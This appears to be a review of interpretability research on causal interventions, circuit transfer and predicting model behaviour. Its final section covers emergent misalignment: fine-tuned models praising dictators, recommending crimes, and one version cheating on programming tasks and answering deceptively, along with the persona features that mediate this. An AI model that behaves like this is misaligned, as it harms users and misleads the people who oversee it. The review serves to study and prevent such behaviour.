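Replacing an activation with one from another input is safer, but it can still create combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, push activations away from their natural distribution.

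This does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which it does. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and the researcher adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activations of a B input. The output changes to A, as expected. For one of the B inputs, however, it changes only because the intervention activates a neuron that is inactive for every natural input. The experiment can therefore mislead the researcher about how the network recognises A, because it relies on a pathway that the network never uses for natural inputs.

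Searching for a subspace makes this kind of error easier to make. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes an illusion that swapping activations along arbitrary directions can create. Suppose one neuron is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but has no effect on the rest of the network. A second neuron is always 0, but any other value would change the answer. If researchers take the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a run with activations (1, 0) and swap it into a run with activations (−1, 0), the second run's activations become (0, 1). The answer changes, so the diagonal looks like a mediator, although neither neuron transmits the input's effect to the answer in normal use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the argument.

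Researchers can at least measure how far an intervention moves activations from their natural values. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how Google's Gemma 3 arrives at the confidence it states in its answers. Copying activations at one position in the text restored 24.3% of the stated confidence, and copying them at the next position restored none. The interventions shifted activations by similar amounts at both positions, so unnatural activations alone could not explain the difference.

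Another option is to penalise DAS for producing unnatural activations. When Grant and colleagues did this in a test on artificial data, the distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The alignments also worked better on classes left out of the search. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

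### Components that make up for others

Removing a component can also understate its importance, because the rest of the network may compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. They measure it in logits, the scores that a model assigns to possible answers before converting them into probabilities. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a simple approximation:

change in logit ≈ −(direct contribution of the removed head) + self-repair

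If a head contributes 3 logits to the right answer and other heads make up for 2 of them when it is removed, the score falls by only 1. This compensation can be substantial. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the largest GPT-2 recovered 0.97 logits after researchers removed ten heads, and 0.51 of this came from other heads and neuron blocks contributing more.

The components that compensate are hard to find in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads for the naming task in the smallest standard GPT-2. When the paper ranks heads by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, not much better than chance. When it ranks them by how much more they matter once the main heads are removed, this rises to 94%.

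It is tempting to think of the backups as switching on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of them are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time. When the main component's signal weakens, so does the opposition. They describe a component's contribution to the right answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in normal operation, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. For a counterweight, γ is negative. With own = 1 and γ = −3, for instance, the component lowers the right answer's score by 2 in normal operation and raises it by 1 once the signal is gone. It seems to have come to the rescue, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

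In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case against that conclusion for the components they tested, but they chose components whose output favours or suppresses words for truth and falsity. In the naming task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

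The dispute matters for extrapolation because the amount of self-repair varies between inputs, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A head that seems unimportant on the test sentences may matter more on others. If compensation follows a fixed rule, researchers may be able to predict when this will happen.

Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite error in neuroscience. Zebra finches stop singing properly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region, but they recover after permanent damage to it. Sudden silencing disrupts other circuits that depend on the region, which makes the region look more essential to singing than it is.

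### Several explanations for one network

An experiment may identify a real mediator and still leave other explanations open. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits could compute XOR on their own, and each had more than one valid interpretation. Two different algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and each could be mapped to several places in it.

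Yavuz found something similar in real language models. He asked three small models two-step questions. One about *The Lion King*, for example, requires the model to identify Simba before it can reach the answer, Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

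Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer had been low (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been high (4 of 13), though he chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. The neurons also carried more than the intermediate answer, since copying their activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the preference for the right answer.

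Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation lets people predict or control the network. This is reasonable for control, since any subset of components that changes the answer will do. Prediction in a new setting is harder. In the naming task, a component might record that the giver was the second person named, or that the giver was the last person named. These are the same in a sentence about two people, so no experiment on such sentences can show which one the component records, but they predict different answers in a sentence about three people.

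### Searches that find a mediator that is not there

DAS considers only linear directions, but a network might store a variable in a more complicated form. Researchers could search for such forms using non-linear maps between activations and variables. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that, without some limit on these maps, the search can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it, with perfect accuracy. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all information about the input and that every possible answer results from some setting of the layer's activations.

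Because the activations still contain the whole sentence, a flexible enough map can compute the variable from them, even if the network never does. The map can then produce new activations that make the network give the required answer.

This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues applied non-linear maps to the naming task in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained models with random settings, which cannot do the task. The largest model they used began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

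That seems to favour linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. However, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components did substantially better at locating variables in the MIB benchmark. A higher score alone does not show whether those methods found real variables that linear ones miss or whether their maps did part of the computing.

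It can help to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, where there is no mediator to find, and to test the alignment on names that the search has never seen. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear map on new names, it failed, which suggests that it had memorised the names in its training sentences instead of finding how the model tells the two people apart.

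## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and in other models

Finding a mediator on one set of sentences does not show what the network will do with others, but Huang and colleagues tested whether it helps to predict this. Working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, they located internal variables behind its correct answers to familiar prompts. They then used those variables to predict which of its answers to altered prompts would be right.

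### Five tasks and ten alterations

| Task | What the model must do | Two alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Give the name that appears only once in a short text | Names of ancient Chinese poets; a reworded text and question |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two others | A different currency symbol; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | A prompt in Japanese; two worked examples from the same country |
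| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option claiming that the answer is A |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Longer passages from the books; a reworded question |

The altered prompts are out-of-distribution inputs because they differ from the prompts the researchers used to fit their predictors. The tasks stay the same, so a model with a sound method should still succeed. Huang and colleagues chose alterations that made the model fail more often. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 71% on the reworded naming task, but only from 97% to 96% with longer Harry Potter passages.

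They compared their methods with two existing kinds of predictor, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is based on the probability the model gives to the words of its own answer. A correctness probe, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, takes the model's activations as input.

### From a mediator to a prediction

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that a new correct answer will usually come from the same internal steps as earlier correct answers. In the naming task, the network records whether the person it should name came first or second. An alignment search on correctly answered prompts finds where it stores this position. For a new prompt, the method has three steps:

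1. Run the network and note its answer. Suppose the prompt is about Li Bai and Du Fu, and the answer is Li Bai, who came first.
2. Copy the stored position into runs on old prompts that the network answered correctly, such as one about Tom and Anna. This is an interchange intervention.
3. Count how often the network now names the person who came first, here Tom.

If this happens with nine of ten old prompts, the new answer scores 0.9. If it happens with only five, the copied activation probably held no clear position, and the network may have arrived at Li Bai another way.

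The method doesn't need wrong answers to learn from, or correct answers for the new prompts. But it checks the network's answers only against each other, so a network that has learned the wrong country for a city may store that country clearly and pass the check.

Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute because it avoids the reruns. Researchers train a simple classifier to predict the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from its activation, and use the classifier's certainty as the score. A probability of 0.98 for "first" suggests a correct answer, while a probability of 0.55 suggests a mistake.

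### How well the methods predicted mistakes

Huang and colleagues measured success with the AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

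Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 altered settings, and it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The price task shows the difference:

| Method | Familiar prompts | New currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Correctness probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

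The correctness probe was the best of these on familiar prompts and the worst once the currency changed. It had presumably learned signs of error specific to the original wording.

A correctness probe trained on the causal variables also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, so reading the right variable did not prevent the drop. Counterfactual simulation did well when researchers scored the reruns by picking out the "yes" or "no" in each reply, but a simpler version that compared the opening words scored only 0.624. The experiment therefore supports testing a mediator through counterfactual simulation more strongly than it supports reading mediators in general.

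The country task shows more clearly what happens as prompts become harder. Each prompt gave two example cities from one country and asked about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation performed almost equally well, at 0.933 and 0.932. When they came from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the performance of the best confidence score fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still reached 0.931.

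### Where the advantage shrinks

Counterfactual simulation helped less on MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects from abstract algebra to international law. Researchers don't know how the model works out the answers. They know only how it keeps track of the position of the option it has chosen, a step common to all the questions, and this doesn't show whether it worked out the answer correctly. On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the confidence score's 0.810. With the misleading extra option, it scored higher than the confidence score, 0.810 to 0.770.

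Some variables strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly. They tended to be in the network's early layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right, and that the errors therefore arise later. Comparative process tracing has the same weakness if researchers examine only an early stage.

The outcome being predicted was correctness, which is not the same as safety. The Harry Potter task comes closest to a safety test, because a mistake there means disobeying an instruction. Its results were mixed. With longer passages, a confidence score beat counterfactual simulation by 0.931 to 0.860. With the reworded question, counterfactual simulation led by 0.772 to 0.739, but its results varied between repeats by more than this difference. A low score also doesn't show what kind of mistake to expect or how much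 harm it would do.

A high AUC-ROC can also exaggerate how useful the warnings would be. Huang and colleagues tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but with the new currency symbol the model was wrong only 9% of the time. At that error rate, a warning system that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones would flag 72 of the 90 wrong answers in every 1,000, along with 182 of the 910 right ones. About 72% of its warnings would be false alarms.

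### Signs that predict without causing

An internal sign can also predict behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepts any string with equally many opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting, as in "(())". All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The rules disagree about strings such as ")(", which the networks had never seen.

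Some networks counted brackets, while others followed the nesting rule. A few one-layer networks judged the new strings by their first symbol, although that rule could not have classified the familiar strings as accurately as they did. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was left over from early in training and the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so the heads were useful for prediction. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the rule less often, as expected if those heads had helped to apply it. Networks with the other type followed it more often, so those heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence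 predicted that a network would follow it.

These heads resemble eyelid colour, which in the iron-tablet example predicts exam results without affecting them. Such a sign is useful as long as whatever connects it with the outcome stays the same. Li and colleagues could learn the connection from hundreds of similarly trained networks, but nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a large commercial model.

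Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models had learned, whereas Huang and colleagues predicted which answers of a single model would be right, so their results do not contradict each other. But Li and colleagues' findings weaken the common assumption that a component that matters little on familiar inputs will matter little elsewhere. Spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on others.

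### Circuits tested on other prompts

Much of this research concerns whole circuits instead of single variables. Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which compares three scores:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

Each score is the right answer's logit minus an alternative answer's logit. To score the circuit, researchers replace all activity outside it with activity from a different prompt. For the baseline, they replace the circuit's activity too. If the score is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and −1 for the baseline, faithfulness is (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8.

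In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task stays faithful on another. They used three models and four tasks, with versions that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of versions, they checked whether each circuit did as well on the other version as that version's own circuit, allowing for noise. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7.

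One of the larger failures came from a memory task. A prompt might state that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then ask what box D contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, a change in the task that a person would not consider important.

Circuits were less fragile in a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions. In the overall count, any shortfall larger than the noise is a failure, so some of the 86 one-way results may be modest declines.

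A circuit with high faithfulness can combine two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined parts of both. A researcher who tested only the mixture could have mistaken it for a single mechanism and expected it to work on other tasks.

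### Different parts need not mean a different mechanism

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared circuits' connections instead of testing what the circuits do. They studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. In the smallest standard GPT-2, sentences with different structures fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues argue that finding a task's complete circuit may be impossible because people can express the task in countless ways.

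They also found a circuit in one sentence that should have encouraged plural verbs, but when they used it on another sentence, the model favoured singular verbs. Training networks with few active connections, which tends to produce smaller circuits, did not clearly help, because it made circuits overlap more across different tasks as well as across different wordings.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* why comparing connections can mislead. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections when found with equally common words and 36.6% when found with words of different frequency, so most of the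 variation between circuits was unrelated to word frequency.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. Connections found only with rare words, for example, improved performance on common words almost as much as on rare ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

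Some transfers were still imperfect. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

Their result weakens Wu and colleagues' general argument, which relies mostly on overlap. It does not explain away the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because those were failures in what the circuits did. Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer in that study, where the median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. The safest reading is that researchers have to run a circuit on the new prompts to find out whether it transfers,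 and that changing the words is a much milder test than changing the structure of the question.

The choice of comparison prompts can also determine whether a search finds a circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looked for circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B by comparing prompts that involve a behaviour with prompts that do not. For toxic text, using unrelated harmless text as the comparison changed most of the circuit's connections, but the circuit's effect on behaviour was similar. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the search failed if the comparison prompts did not share the original multiple-choice format.

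### A change of circuit as a warning

If a model uses one method throughout a task, its circuit should be much the same for every version of the task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B, using numbers of one to eight digits. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much cutting each one hurt performance. The rankings formed roughly five groups: one for sums of equally long numbers, one for sums of numbers whose lengths differed by one digit, one for sums with a one-digit second number, and two for the remaining sums, split by whether the first or the second number was longer.

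The order of two numbers doesn't change their sum, but it affected the model's accuracy. In some cases, swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20%. Accuracy also dropped sharply between some neighbouring groups, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit and a seven-digit number. It declined more smoothly within groups.

A change of circuit is therefore a plausible warning that a test result may not carry over. It is less reliable than a failed interchange intervention, because the copying experiments show that circuits can differ while computing the same thing. Sun's evidence is also correlational, so harder sums might change both the circuit and the accuracy. *Inside-Out* similarly uses the circuits of image models to estimate their performance on new, unlabelled data.

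### When the new setting is another model

Developers regularly replace their models, so researchers may soon need to apply a finding about one version to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify doing so. A model's architecture, training data and initial random parameter values can each affect the mechanisms it develops. Even two models with the same architecture may use differently numbered attention heads for the same job, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary.

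Trott proposes five ways in which the mechanisms of two models might correspond:

| Correspondence | What the models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the components appear |
| Positional | The layer they are in, or how far through the network they are |
| Relational | How they interact with other components |
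| Configurational | The region or shape they occupy in the space of possible parameters or activations |

He tested two of these, timing and position, with a simple kind of attention head that looks at the token immediately before the current one. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions trained from different random seeds, which set the starting values. He gave all 36 models the same ten English stories at 16 points in their training, and calculated for each head

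R = average share of attention given to the preceding token

At every model size, R for the strongest head rose steeply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads reached higher values of R.

The heads' position was less consistent. Among the smallest models, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was only some evidence that they were more common in the middle layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies how models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, also reports that the layer containing the key heads varied across versions of the smallest Pythia model, even though performance developed similarly.

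The agreement in timing is less informative than the 95% figure makes it look. Any curves that rise once, at roughly the same time, will closely resemble each other. Looking at the previous token is also a basic operation, and all the models learned from the same data. Trott chose this case because it should be easy, reasoning that if mechanisms did not correspond here, they would be unlikely to correspond elsewhere. He also acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attended and did not test what they contributed to the models' predictions.

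### What "the same mechanism" would have to mean

Trott considers shared function the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and treats the other four correspondences as additional evidence. Function matters most for predicting behaviour. Timing and position can help researchers find a component, but a component that appears at the expected time and in the expected layer may still do something different.

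The bracket networks had two or three layers, learned from the same kind of data and were almost perfect on familiar strings. Yet whether they counted brackets or checked nesting could depend on training settings and the random seed. Tests on familiar strings would not have revealed which rule a new network had learned. To predict one model's behaviour from another's, researchers therefore need both models to compute the same function on the inputs of interest, not only on those where they were first compared.

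There is some evidence that functions persist even when the components that perform them change. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that followed the naming task and another task through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual components changed, but the algorithm stayed stable. Hu and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers may have to describe a mechanism more abstractly to find what stays constant. They cite a similar finding that separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features but much the same subspaces.

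Of these cases, later stages of one model's training are the most similar to an updated version of a model. But developers may also retrain a model to follow instructions differently or to refuse certain requests, which could change both how the model computes a variable and how it uses that variable.

An invented example shows why both links matter. Suppose the old version of a model internally compares prices correctly on 95% of altered prompts. Its answer is right 98% of the time when the comparison is correct and 50% of the time otherwise, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.956. The new version makes the comparison correctly on only 80% of the prompts. If the link from comparison to answer is unchanged, its accuracy should be 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.884. But if the update also made the model defer to a price that the user suggests, a correct comparison might lead to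 a right answer only 70% of the time. Accuracy would then be 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.66.

This calculation is the same as for iron tablets in a new district, and it also fails if the mediator's effect on the outcome changes. That effect is easier to check in a language model, because researchers can measure it by running interchange interventions in the new version. They also have to look for paths that bypass the comparison, and deferring to the user might be one.

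If researchers can run the new model on the new prompts and know the right answers, checking the model's answers is usually a better test than studying its mechanism. Studying the mechanism is more useful when nobody has the right answers, as with Huang and colleagues' method, or when the prompts that matter are too varied to try in advance.

Trott considers a related objection, that automated tools could soon search each new model from scratch, so nobody would need to generalise from old ones. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models differ to make sense of the results. The results can also depend on how circuits are found and scored. *CircuitKIT* (2026) searched several families of models for circuits for two tasks, the naming task and one about which number is greater. All twelve circuits recovered at least 91% of the behaviour by a measure based on patching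 activations, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 by a measure based on ablation. In another test, two search methods found equally faithful circuits for the naming task, but one circuit included none of the heads that earlier research had identified.

A new search can therefore succeed without showing that the new model works like the old one. The earlier study gives researchers a specific algorithm to test, such as "record who was named first, then choose that person or the other". They can check whether swapping the variable that records who was named first changes the new model's answers as the algorithm predicts, including on prompts with three names or unfamiliar wording. If it does, the old finding can help predict the new model's answers even if the variable is in a different layer and uses different heads.

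## A shared internal cause of misbehaviour across unrelated tasks

Developers fine-tune a model for a particular job by training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on examples with a narrow fault, such as insecure code, sometimes makes a model give harmful answers on subjects the examples never mention, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In mediation terms, the fine-tuning is the treatment and misbehaviour on other subjects is the outcome. If one internal feature were the mediator, measuring it might show that a model will misbehave in situations nobody has tested.

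### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and co-authors discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) explains that the examples never acknowledged the flaws. After the fine-tuning, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

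Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and co-authors picked the eight after seeing the answers, because they were interesting. The 6% figure is therefore the better measure of how far the misalignment spread. On the same kind of test, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

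The experiment had two main controls. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to similar requests did not become misaligned. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the request said the code was for a security course. The second control suggests that the spread of misalignment depends on what the examples imply about whoever is answering, and not on the code alone.

### How researchers found persona features

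In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first showed that emergent misalignment does not require training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and all eight datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

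They then searched for a mediator in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features at a middle layer.
2. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
3. They strengthened these features in the original model and weakened them in the misaligned ones, keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Ten features stood out.
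4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm. They suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly elsewhere.

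Even in this study, more than one feature mediated the misbehaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by strengthening any single feature.

Anthropic's persona vectors are derived from a description of a trait instead of from a misaligned model. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the vector as the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Drake and Eberstadt built one this way in Qwen2.5-32B, and adding it to the model's activations caused broad misalignment. But the vector overlapped only modestly with the direction they had derived from misaligned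 answers, and the changes from fine-tuning on insecure code were not concentrated along the vector. So even if adding a direction causes misalignment, fine-tuning does not necessarily cause misalignment through that same direction.

### How much of the effect runs through the feature

Strengthening a feature tests only the link from mediator to outcome, and researchers can push the feature further than fine-tuning would. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's search in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the misalignment was not a side effect of disturbing the model. However, the features that fine-tuning changed most did not have the strongest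 effects.

Removing a direction from a model that is already misaligned gives a better idea of the mediated share:

- In Nadaf's test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%).
- Drake and Eberstadt cut the rate from 21% to 10%, or by about half.
- Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cut it from 4.48% to 1.30% in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, or by 71%.

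By these rough estimates, about 30% to 65% of the effect does not pass through the direction. Removing the direction sets its value to zero, so the remaining effect is a controlled direct effect. Estimating the natural direct effect would require setting the direction to its value before fine-tuning.

Nadaf also found a small group of directions in the original model and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in the training examples. The intervention may just have prevented the model from learning to give that advice, in which case it blocked the treatment itself and is little evidence of how misbehaviour spreads to unrelated tasks.

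Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, avoided most of this problem. They identified 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing it with a copy trained on bad financial advice. They then fine-tuned new copies on six other subjects with an added penalty:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × penalty

The penalty grows with the square of each feature's movement in the harmful direction, and λ sets its weight. At one setting, broad misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the models learned the narrow fault almost as well as without the penalty. Penalising random features did not work.

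This is the strongest evidence that different kinds of bad advice spread by a shared route, because penalising features found with one subject prevented the spread from six others. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, however, misalignment returned despite the penalty, and they found other features in the same layer that could produce it. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's while the trained model wrote its answer eliminated the misalignment again. All of the misalignment therefore seems to pass through that layer, but only some of it through the 20 penalised features.

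### Whether separately trained models share one direction

If all misaligned models used the same direction in their activations, researchers could find it in one model and look for it in the next. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The models' activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

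In Olmo, Li and colleagues found similar directions for some tasks but not others. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, so treating that direction as a general cause of misbehaviour would have made the model worse.

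The two results are compatible, because all three of Nadaf's models were trained on bad advice. Format also matters, since the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content. The shared cause may therefore be specific to a type of training data.

### Prediction or explanation afterwards?

The activation of the "toxic persona" feature perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the others. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature by comparing such models, so this result mostly explains a spread of misbehaviour they had already seen.

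Two of their other results come closer to prediction. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, though the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That version scored 0% on the main test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it did not have. Strengthening the toxic persona feature did not produce this particular behaviour, so the feature may have been a sign of the behaviour rather than its cause.

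Drake and Eberstadt instead measured how much the persona direction helps a model fit a dataset. This measure correctly ranked four datasets by how much misalignment they caused. Four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would be correct about 4% of the time.

A rival explanation does without personas. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's activations:

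distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt and the average example

The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, but only −0.07 in the original models. Models told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a general evil persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

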